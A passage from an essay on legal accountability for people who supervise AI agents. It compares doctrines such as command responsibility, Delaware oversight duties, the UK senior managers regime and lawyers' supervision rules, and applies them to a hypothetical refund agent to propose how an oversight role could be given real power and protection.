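In a case about a prison camp at Čelebići in Bosnia, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice but disputed that anyone had formally appointed him. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a more prominent figure in the area, because prosecutors had not proved that he controlled the camp. A company that applied this test to an AI agent would find out who could actually stop the agent, regardless of the name in its register.

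The leading case on Article 28 shows how much judges can disagree about what someone could have done. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its members murdered, raped and looted. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a commander to investigate troops in a foreign country. It also held that a commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges shouldn't use hindsight to list what he might have done. The dissenting judges thought he had enough control and had done far too little with it.

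In an older case, decided without these limits, a US military commission condemned General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in 1945 for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and control over his troops, and had then charged him with failing to control them. A retailer would do something similar, with far less at stake, if it took away an owner's power to pause an agent and then disciplined the owner for letting it run.

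### Company directors and officers in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a separate duty of oversight. It began with *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that included illegal payments to doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reasonable system for reporting problems to the board.

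Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The second kind of claim usually alleges that directors ignored "red flags", meaning clear warnings of wrongdoing. In both cases shareholders must show bad faith, which requires that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who made an honest but poor attempt are not liable.

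These claims rarely succeed, but courts let some proceed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell's ice cream that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream. Managers had been receiving worrying test results without passing them to the board.

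In January 2023 the *McDonald's* ruling extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas, and must deal with red flags or report them upwards. A chief executive's area is the whole company, while a head of human resources is mainly responsible for that department. The case ended five weeks later without a trial, after Laster found that the directors had responded to the reports they received.

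This part of the ruling suits AI agents well because it matches an officer's duty to what that officer oversees. An officer who lacks the power to fix a problem can still comply by telling someone who has it. But a junior employee who owns one agent is unlikely to be an officer. And because the duty is owed to the company, a customer harmed by the agent could not sue under it.

### Senior managers in UK finance

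The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime comes closest to creating accountable roles in the sense used here, because firms have to state in advance who is responsible for what. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to attribute failures to any one executive. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

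Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a statement of responsibilities, a document setting out what they are responsible for managing. When the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against a senior manager if it can show that the manager was responsible for the relevant activity and didn't take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach. Penalties can include a fine, a public censure and a ban from the industry.

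The original law would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped that rule in 2016 before it took effect, so the regulator must now prove that the steps were inadequate. A careful manager still keeps records, because it is difficult to explain years later why a decision seemed sensible. Under its guidance, the FCA judges managers by what they knew or ought to have known at the time. Among other things, it considers whether they delegated to suitable people and oversaw the work.

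The regime also handles staff changes better than most. Larger firms must take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need, usually in a handover note. Since April 2026, a stand-in for a senior manager can stay in the role while the regulator considers their application, if the firm applies within 12 weeks. The FCA applies the conduct rules for senior managers to the stand-in in the meantime.

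The most relevant enforcement case concerns a bank's supervision of a supplier. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that SABIS, a company in the same group, had built and was to run. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers then had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. He had relied on SABIS's confirmation that it was ready without finding out enough about the basis for it, even though SABIS depended on dozens of subcontractors.

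Abarca's position allowed him to question the supplier, though other people were closer to the failure. The PRA described the questions he should have asked. An executive who lets an AI vendor update a model on the vendor's word that it works is doing something quite similar.

Cases like Abarca's are rare, however. Most penalties against senior managers have concerned their own behaviour. Regulators fined Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The two actions in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) for April concern a failure to be open and cooperative with the PRA and an alleged lack of integrity. With so few decisions about poor supervision, it is hard for managers to know which steps would be enough. The regime may also change. According to Simmons & Simmons, a bill to remove its more prescriptive requirements from statute was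 before the House of Lords in July.

### What the FCA expects of managers who use AI

The senior managers regime assigns nobody a specific responsibility for AI, so firms have to allocate it themselves. The FCA has refused to write separate rules for AI, preferring to rely on existing frameworks. In December 2025, FCA executive Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

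The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted more than that, and on 20 January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on "the accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers" when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Reuters (2026) reported that the committee wanted the guidance to cover how far senior managers should have to understand the systems they oversee.

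Some in the industry objected that making managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA thinks it reasonable to expect some understanding from them, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular answer, but a manager can know how often it has been wrong, what it has permission to do and who can switch it off. A manager who can't find out these things could reasonably decide not to deploy it.

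In July the Mills Review, which the FCA had commissioned on AI in retail finance, left the senior managers regime unchanged. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman nevertheless expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. The promised guidance, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), followed on 19 October and gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's work with firms. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance's three main subjects are governance and accountability, treatment of customers, and operational resilience.

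The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a press alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expect it to follow up with closer supervision and enforcement.

On 24 November the FCA added a statement on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which confirmed that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI or bought it. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations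 for agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have given an agent. For example, a customer might approve each payment or let the agent act within set limits.

The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline, but it may not have answered the committee's question. Before the November statement, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The November statement is more specific about what a firm must understand, but a senior manager must still judge how many of an agent's decisions somebody should check, how often to test the agent, and how many errors are too many. Examples of good practice can help, but a manager won't know whether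 those judgements were good enough until the FCA brings a case.

### Supervising lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have had more experience of answering for AI errors, because they have repeatedly cited court cases that chatbots invented. Most US states base their rules of professional conduct on model rules published by the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that every lawyer in the firm follows the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that this person follows them.

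Failing to supervise is a breach in itself. A lawyer is also responsible for a colleague's misconduct if they ordered or knowingly ratified it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible if they knew about the misconduct in time to avoid or reduce its consequences but didn't take reasonable action. A supervisor who finds out too late to help is not responsible under this rule.

Rule 5.3 imposes similar duties on lawyers who oversee nonlawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, and many lawyers now read the rule as covering software. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises managers to set clear policies on generative AI and supervisors to make sure staff are trained to use it.

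When courts punish lawyers for invented citations, though, they often rely on the simpler rule that a lawyer who signs a document vouches for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the result without checking the cases. A federal judge in New York ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the lawyer who drafted a motion with an AI tool had to pay $3,000, and two colleagues who signed it without reading it had to pay $1,000 each.

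*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) was harsher and went further up the hierarchy. Butler Snow lawyers were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons in a suit by a prisoner. Matthew Reeves, a partner, used ChatGPT to find citations and added them to motions that his colleague William Cranford had drafted. Cranford signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, was named in the signature block. None of the three checked the citations, several of which were false.

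Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to their clients, and to opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She thought fines and embarrassment had plainly failed to deter other lawyers. But she did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it for research. She also released two other lawyers.

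Lunsford hadn't used ChatGPT, and nobody showed that he knew Reeves had. Still, his punishment looks less like scapegoating than Vasquez's prosecution does. He led the group, his name on the motion meant he vouched for it to the court, and he could have had someone look up every citation in an afternoon. That check is also much easier than spotting a slightly wrong refund among hundreds of correct ones, because looking up a case gives a clear answer.

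Some judges penalise firms instead of individual lawyers. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of a California case found false citations in a brief that two firms had worked on. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to penalise any of the lawyers personally. Penalising a firm makes sense when several people each assumed that another had checked the work, but it is less helpful to a client who wants to know which lawyer to avoid.

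### The doctrines compared

| Doctrine | Authority | Knowledge | Conduct required | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent supervision | A personal duty to supervise the worker or task | Knew or should have known of the danger | Reasonable steps | Had no warning, acted reasonably, or delegated with care |
| Responsible corporate officer | A position with power to prevent or correct the violation | None | Prevent the violation or promptly correct it | Was powerless to do so |
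| Command responsibility | Effective control in practice | Knew or should have known; for civilians, knew or consciously disregarded clear information | All necessary and reasonable measures within their power | Lacked control or knowledge, or took reasonable measures |
| Delaware oversight duty | Director, or officer for their own area | Knew that they were neglecting their duty | A good-faith effort to set up reporting and respond to red flags | Made an honest effort, even a poor one |
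| UK senior managers regime | Responsible for managing the activity | No separate test, but what they should have known affects what was reasonable | Reasonable steps to prevent the breach | The regulator must prove that the steps fell short |
| ABA Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | Manager or direct supervisor | None for failing to supervise; actual knowledge for another's misconduct | Reasonable efforts, and remedial action while it can help | Made reasonable efforts, or learned too late |

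Every doctrine in the table requires some kind of authority, so the law doesn't punish supervisors simply for having the title. But the weight given to a job title varies widely between doctrines. In *Park* it was strong evidence of power, whereas Delalić was acquitted because his standing in the area didn't prove that he controlled the camp. When a prosecutor has to prove less about what a supervisor knew, a fair result depends more on looking closely at what power the supervisor had.

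None of the doctrines has a separate test for whether a person could have sustained the attention their job required. A defendant would have to raise this as part of the argument that their conduct was reasonable. An overseer could call a psychologist to explain how often careful people miss rare errors. The same evidence would count against an executive who chose the overseer's checks as the main safeguard, since the research has been public for decades.

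### The refund case under these rules

Most of this law would not apply directly to the refund case. The retailer's refunds do not involve food safety, war crimes or legal ethics, and courts are reluctant to award negligence damages to people who have lost only money. The doctrines are more useful as tests a retailer could use when deciding whom to discipline.

An owner who could check 20 decisions a day but couldn't pause the agent or test a new model would have a good defence under *Park*, having had no power to prevent or correct the fault. The owner would also lack effective control in the sense of the Čelebići judgment. *Canter* gives the owner less protection, because the retailer did delegate a specific task to the owner, who could be personally at fault for doing it carelessly. But the owner would be responsible only for the checks, and one who compared each request with the policy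 and still missed an error acted reasonably, or at least no worse than most people would have.

If the owner could pause the agent, however, the owner had effective control, and the dispute would be about knowledge. About ten wrong decisions appeared on the owner's screen in 49 days, so one could fairly argue that the owner should have known. But under the more lenient rule for civilian superiors, a prosecutor would need to show that the owner consciously ignored clear information, and one unnoticed mistake about every five days would not prove that.

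By contrast, the executive who approved the agent and the vendor's contract never saw a wrong refund, so they would probably escape liability under any test that requires actual knowledge. In Delaware, even an officer with a poor monitoring system would avoid liability if they had tried in good faith to set one up, and £9,800 of mistaken refunds would not suggest bad faith. Under *Park*, however, ignorance would be no defence, and the executive had the authority to demand a test before each update but didn't use it.

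The UK regime would probably give the most sensible answer. Suppose the retailer were a bank and the agent decided refunds of card charges. The executive's statement of responsibilities would cover the agent, and the FCA would have to prove that the executive had not taken reasonable steps. Abarca's case suggests the FCA would ask whether the executive had found out how the vendor tested its updates, and whether anyone at the bank had the job of testing them again. An executive who had seen to both might well have taken reasonable steps, even if staff had quietly stopped doing the tests.

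Liability is easier to judge once the finance department notices the fault in week 17. An executive who hears about it and lets the agent carry on has both power and knowledge. If another 28 wrong refunds go out the following week, the executive would struggle to find a defence under any of these tests. If the owner had reported the fault and had no power to stop the agent, they would have done what the *McDonald's* ruling requires even of an officer.

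### When prosecutors charge the nearest operator

These protections apply only to people accused of supervising badly, not to those accused of causing the harm directly, and prosecutors can often choose which accusation to make. Negligent homicide, for example, requires proof that the defendant caused a death through a serious departure from reasonable care, but not that the defendant had authority over the system. A prosecutor can therefore charge the nearest operator, as in Vasquez's case, without examining who designed the job.

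In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, needed the sedative Versed for a patient. She typed "VE" into a computerised medicine cabinet, which was set to list drugs by their generic names, and found nothing. She used an override and took out vecuronium, which causes paralysis. The patient died. Vaught missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and admitted her mistakes. She also said that nurses at the hospital used the override every day. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and she received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital.

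The jury convicted Vaught for an error she could have avoided by reading the label. But no legal doctrine required anyone to ask who had configured the cabinet or why staff overrode it so often. A prosecutor can more easily prove that a nurse didn't read a vial's label than prove which of many managers should have changed a hospital's routine.

Prosecutors can choose to charge managers with ordinary criminal offences. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. Peter Nielsen was the only air traffic controller at work, because his colleague was resting. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed them, had tolerated this practice at night, and maintenance work had shut down some of the equipment that might have warned him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, three of them managers. Nielsen never stood trial,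 because a man who had lost his family in the crash killed him in 2004. The case therefore doesn't show what prosecutors would have done if he had lived.

This is a serious objection to relying on supervisory doctrines to prevent scapegoating, but it matters far more for some agents than others. Carelessness can be a crime when someone dies, so a nurse who oversees an agent that prepares drug doses could face prison. Someone who carelessly approves a wrong refund has usually committed no offence, because fraud and theft require dishonesty, so the main risk for the owner of a refund agent is dismissal. Legislators could protect the nurse with a rule like the UK's immunity for people in self-driving cars, which applies to the person who would otherwise face the charge.

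### Where an agent differs from a subordinate

Several of these doctrines apply only if someone below the supervisor has done wrong. Article 28 requires the forces to have committed crimes, and part of Rule 5.1 requires another lawyer to have broken the rules, neither of which an AI agent can do. If a commander carelessly released a lethal autonomous system, a court that read Article 28 strictly would find that no subordinate had committed a crime, and so that the commander had no command responsibility. Prosecutors would have to treat the commander as the direct perpetrator, which usually requires proof of intention or knowledge. Rules about the supervisor's own efforts, such as the UK's, avoid this gap because they start from a breach by the firm.

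Delegating to an agent also differs from delegating to a person. *Canter* protects a manager who hands a task to a responsible subordinate because the subordinate takes on a duty. They can refuse a bad instruction, ask for help or warn the manager that the work is going wrong, and they can lose their job if they don't. An agent may be able to raise an alarm, but it owes nobody a duty. If courts let an executive use "I delegated it to a well-tested agent" as a defence, responsibility would pass to something that can't be held responsible. The executive should be able to rely on the people who tested and monitored the agent, but only to the extent that those people had a fair chance of doing it well.

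In other ways a supervisor has more control over an agent than over any employee. The deployer can record everything the agent does, rerun its decisions and stop it instantly without going through a disciplinary process. A supervisor who claims to have been powerless over an agent will therefore be less convincing than one who says the same about a stubborn colleague. But where a vendor controls the model, a supervisor may be able to stop an agent without having any say in how it behaves while it runs.

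Knowledge may be the hardest element to transfer to AI agents. A shop manager who learns that a clerk steals has learned something unusual and must act on it, but anyone who deploys a refund agent knows from the start that some of its decisions will be wrong. If that general knowledge counted as knowledge of wrongdoing, every supervisor of an agent would always have it, while a supervisor could avoid knowing about any particular wrong decision by never checking. A workable test would be whether the supervisor knew, or should have known, that errors had become more frequent or more serious than the organisation had agreed to accept. The retailer never agreed on a figure, so in week 10 neither the owner nor the executive could have said whether four wrong refunds a day was too many.

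## What gives an accountable role real substance

After harm has happened, courts usually ask whether a supervisor had power and knowledge. An employer can ask this before an agent starts work, while the supervisor's job can still be changed. A supervisor who lacks either will be little help when the agent goes wrong, and it will be unfair to blame them afterwards.

### Four conditions, and what happens without each

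Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out when a person can reduce the risks of an AI system they oversee. They concluded that the person needs four things:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what they could do and what would follow.
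- **Self-control:** they can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

On this account, the first three make a person morally responsible for how they deal with a risk, and adding the fourth makes them effective. How much of each they need depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing a system that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem to the provider.

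The refund case can show whether all four are necessary. Suppose the retailer's owner has all four. In week 10, the owner opens a refund that breaks the policy, recognises the error and pauses the agent, so the fault ends that day.

An owner without causal power can recognise the error but can't pause the agent. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where people ignore whatever the overseer does. A button that halts a whole production line is an unattractive option, but still a real one. A reporting line falls somewhere between a pseudo-option and a real one. If the owner can only email a manager, the owner should answer for sending the email, and the manager for the four wrong decisions a day that follow it.

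Without knowledge, the owner can pause the agent but doesn't know when to. Gaube and colleagues divide this condition into having the relevant information, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. The division is useful because each part needs a different remedy. If the owner never learned that the model had changed, the retailer needs a better notice system. If the owner skimmed past the delivery date, a clearer screen or more time might help. If the owner saw the date but assumed the agent had a reason, the owner needs a written standard and feedback on past mistakes. Blaming the owner would be unfair in most of these cases, but not if the owner had skipped the training or deleted the vendor's notice unread.

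Power and knowledge may also depend on each other. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An employer that removes an overseer's options may therefore also make the overseer feel less able to judge the situation.

An owner who lacks self-control may have the button and the policy but be too exhausted to use them, because the checks come at the end of a ten-hour shift on the phones. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. By their definition, an owner who arrives drunk also lacks self-control, but few people would accept that as an excuse, since the owner had self-control when they started drinking. An inquiry should therefore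 look for the last point at which someone could have prevented the problem. With the exhausted owner, that was probably when a manager wrote the rota.

Unlike the other conditions, fitting intentions are necessary for the role to be useful but not for blame to be fair. Suppose the owner can do everything the job requires but lets errors through because their bonus depends on fast refunds. The oversight fails, but it is fair to blame the owner, because they could have stopped the agent and chose not to. The retailer should also answer for the bonus. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them.

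An employer can't give anyone good intentions, but it can avoid undermining them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, suggests that motivating and satisfying jobs make suitable intentions more likely. That is plausible, but such a job won't help much if the employer keeps a bonus that works against those intentions.

### Something to lose, and protection from losing it

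Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that holding officials accountable works only if they respond to penalties, which people do because they value their time, pay and rank. But people in moral crumple zones often have plenty to lose and very little discretion.

A person can also have plenty of discretion and little to lose from a failure. The executive who approved the refund agent is in this position if nobody connects them with the vendor contract. An organisation that looks only for crumple zones, meaning people with much to lose and little discretion, will miss this executive.

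Schmitz and Bryson also describe a traditional bargain in which public servants accept narrow discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. By that standard of fairness, the refund owner should have had a clerk's protection from blame, because they had only a clerk's discretion.

People with nothing to lose can still oversee well. A retired accountant who volunteers to check the retailer's refunds might do it conscientiously. But the retailer would depend entirely on the volunteer's character and could do little if the volunteer refused to explain a failure.

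Fear of loss can also stop people from using their powers. Gaube and colleagues treat willingness to act as part of an overseer's ability to intervene, and note that intervening may cause economic or reputational harm. For example, an owner who can pause the system may not do so because the last person who held up refunds got a bad appraisal.

An accountable role seems to need both exposure to punishment and protection from it, which is possible if the two apply to different conduct. The owner should risk punishment for signing off on checks they didn't do, but not for pausing the agent in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

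Small procedural details can upset this balance. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a wrong output stand. IMDA suggests requiring people to write a justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. That is better because approving takes as much writing as rejecting, although people may still learn to paste in the same sentence each time.

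### Four roles that already exist

Legislators have already created several roles that give their holders some of these things. US aviation law requires airlines, charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers to have an "accountable executive". Under *Safety Management Systems* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations, this person must have final authority over operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and retain ultimate responsibility for safety performance. A company therefore can't satisfy the rule by giving the title to a safety officer who has to ask someone else for a budget.

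An airline's accountable executive has power but sees little of the daily work, so the rule requires the executive to appoint enough managers to identify hazards and report back regularly. The company must also run a confidential system for employees to report problems without fear of reprisal. Its safety policy must define unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline, so this protection does not excuse everything an employee might do.

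The rule also requires airlines to assess the risks when they revise an existing system, as well as when they introduce a new one. Under the same duty, the retailer would have had to examine the updated model in week 9, or at least explain why it hadn't.

Germany has created a role closer to the daily operation of a machine. As in aviation, the definition of the role includes its powers. The Road Traffic Act, as published on the government's statute site, Gesetze im Internet, defines the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle as the natural person who can deactivate it during operation and approve driving manoeuvres.

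The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch the road all day. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring and recognise its own limits. When it reaches a limit, it must stop in as safe a place as possible, suggest manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. It must also stop if it loses its radio connection. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor orders it.

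The supervisor's liability reflects this limited task. After an accident, German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. It makes no such presumption against a technical supervisor, who is liable only for a culpable breach of their own duties. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner or operator, is strictly liable, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

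This is a good model for an agent that detects when it needs help, but the refund agent failed to do so. The German arrangement has also had little practical testing, because neither driverless vehicles of this kind nor the next most automated type has come into significant use in Germany.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires public bodies and some companies to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. The organisation must involve the officer early in all data protection matters and provide resources and access to its data processing. To protect the officer's independence, it may not instruct them on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may not hold other duties that create a conflict of interest.

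The organisation, not its data protection officer, remains responsible for complying with the regulation. This is fair because the officer can tell the directors that a system is unlawful but can't switch it off. The officer can reasonably answer for the quality of their advice, while the directors answer for ignoring it. The retailer could appoint a similar adviser on AI, but would still need someone else who could pause the agent.

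The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes closer to giving overseers both power and protection. It covers companies such as food-delivery apps that use software to manage their workers. The people who oversee this software must have the competence, training and authority they need, including the authority to override automated decisions. They must also have protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job. Any decision to suspend or close a worker's account must be made by a human.

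Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is almost no evidence of how well it works. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight but doesn't say how many decisions one person may handle. An overseer with the authority to override 500 account closures but only an hour to review them could read very few. Protection from dismissal also has limits, because an employer may cite poor performance, and the overseer may struggle to show that the overrides were the real reason.

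### Checking whether the role works

A job description can grant all these powers to someone who can't use them in practice. IMDA suggests monitoring how often overseers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take over each review. It warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping. But a low rate can also mean the agent is working well, as the table shows for an owner who checks 20 refund decisions a day for 30 days.

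| Agent's error rate | What the owner does | Expected overrides in 600 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Recognises every error | 6 |
| 1% | Recognises one error in ten | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | Recognises every error | 0.6 |
| 1% | Recognises no errors but rejects 1% of correct decisions | About 6 |

Counting overrides doesn't distinguish the second owner from the third. The fourth owner has the same healthy-looking count as the first, but overrides only valid decisions. An owner could do this to meet a manager's target for overrides. Someone else therefore has to check whether the overrides were right.

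Response times have a similar problem. An owner who approves a long complaint about a faulty kettle in four seconds has not read it, but an experienced person may need only ten seconds to see that a customer returned an unopened box the next day. A long response time doesn't show careful reading either, because the owner may have just left the window open. Comparing times on difficult and easy cases is more informative. An owner who spends the same few seconds on both is probably reading neither.

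IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. This assumes the norm is good. If nine reviewers approve all requests without reading them, and a tenth reads them and rejects some, the analysis will flag the tenth.

Planted errors help distinguish a good agent from an idle reviewer, because somebody knows the right answer. Suppose a colleague adds one wrong decision to the owner's sample every working day. After 20 working days, an owner who recognises half of all errors would catch about ten of the planted ones, while an owner who recognises one in ten would catch about two. If the retailer set the pass mark at six, the first owner would have about a 2% chance of failing and the second about a 1% chance of passing.

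The result also helps estimate the error rate from the override rate. If the owner caught 10 of the 20 planted errors and two genuine ones among 400 ordinary decisions, those 400 probably contained about four genuine errors, or 1%. Counting only the overrides would give 0.5%. The 1% estimate is rough, since it rests on two caught errors.

Planted errors give a false picture of how well an owner catches mistakes if they are easier to spot than real ones. A refund that a colleague invents for a 90-day-old purchase, for example, is easier to spot than an agent's slight misreading of the rule on sale items. The best errors to plant are past mistakes, including ones the owner missed. The colleague should also plant a few unusual decisions that are correct, or an owner who rejects anything odd will get full marks. The software must keep all planted decisions out of the payment system.

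A stop drill tests whether the owner can halt the agent. Someone gives the signal without warning, preferably on a Sunday, and records how long the agent keeps making decisions. At 400 refunds a day spread evenly over 24 hours, a three-hour delay lets through another 50. The drill should also establish whether payments already in the queue still go out, whether the agent restarts by itself, and who deals with customers in the meantime.

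A successful drill shows that the owner could stop the agent, but not that they would in a real incident, because everyone in a drill knows that it will soon be over and that nobody will complain about the delay. A drill announced a week ahead shows even less, because engineers will probably be standing by.

How people were treated after they actually paused the agent is good evidence of whether an owner would be willing to pause it. A director could ask who last paused it, whether the alarm was false, and how that person's next appraisal went. If nobody has ever paused it, perhaps nothing has gone wrong or people are afraid to. Frequent pauses might mean that the owner is nervous or the agent is unreliable. Penalties can also be informal, such as a manager no longer inviting someone to meetings. These won't appear in any record, so confidential interviews would probably reveal more than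 personnel files.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier disasters, describes a pattern it calls "No Bad News", in which an organisation discourages dissent or is hostile to people who identify a problem without an immediate solution. An owner who has just seen a strange refund usually has no solution. If the retailer expects a diagnosis before it accepts a pause, the agent will keep issuing refunds while the owner investigates.

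### The refund role, redesigned

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a one-page "agent charter" for smaller companies. It records the agent's purpose, data, permitted and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. Koch and Wellbrock haven't tested the charter in companies, but one page is a sensible length for a document an owner may need on a Sunday. The retailer also needs a page listing what it owes the owner, because the charter describes only the agent.

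| Part of the role | What the retailer agrees |
|---|---|
| Powers | The owner may pause the agent, return it to the previous model or increase the number of checks without asking anyone. No updated model reaches customers until the owner has tested it. |
| Information | The owner gets notice of every change to the model, policy or memory. The screen shows the customer's original request and the full policy. Customer complaints and finance's corrections go to the owner too. |
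| Workload | The owner has an uninterrupted hour a day for 20 real decisions and a planted error, about two hours a week to look for patterns, and a day to test each update. A trained deputy covers days off. |
| Protection | Nobody penalises the owner for a pause in good faith or for promptly reporting an honest mistake. The owner can go directly to a director, and can give up the role without losing their job. |
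| Limits | The owner answers for the checks, the tests and the use of these powers. The executive answers for the vendor contract, the budget and the error rate the retailer will accept. |

The deputy corrects a flaw in the original role, which required the first owner to sign the record 49 days in a row. No job should require this, and an investigator might reasonably have wondered whether the owner was at work on all those days. The rota should make clear who is on duty each day, because when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found that having two overseers risked diffusing responsibility between them.

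The owner needs milder options than a full pause because a pause is expensive. During a pause, staff would spend 20 hours a day deciding every refund by hand, which costs £400 at £20 an hour. Four wrong decisions a day at £50 each cost £200. Pausing the agent for a day is therefore worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise have continued for more than two days. Going back to the old model costs much less, if the vendor contract keeps it available. The owner could also let the agent decide simple cases while staff handle the kind it gets wrong.

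The executive may want to restart an agent that the owner has paused, and will sometimes be right. The charter should allow this only if the executive records the decision and the reasons for it. The executive then answers for what the agent does as a result of the restart. This follows the principle in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) that answerability should be proportionate to influence and control. The paper also describes authorisation as more than a signature, because whoever authorises an action needs access to the relevant uncertainty and a real opportunity to change, limit or refuse it. The executive should therefore read the owner's reasons for the pause before restarting the agent.

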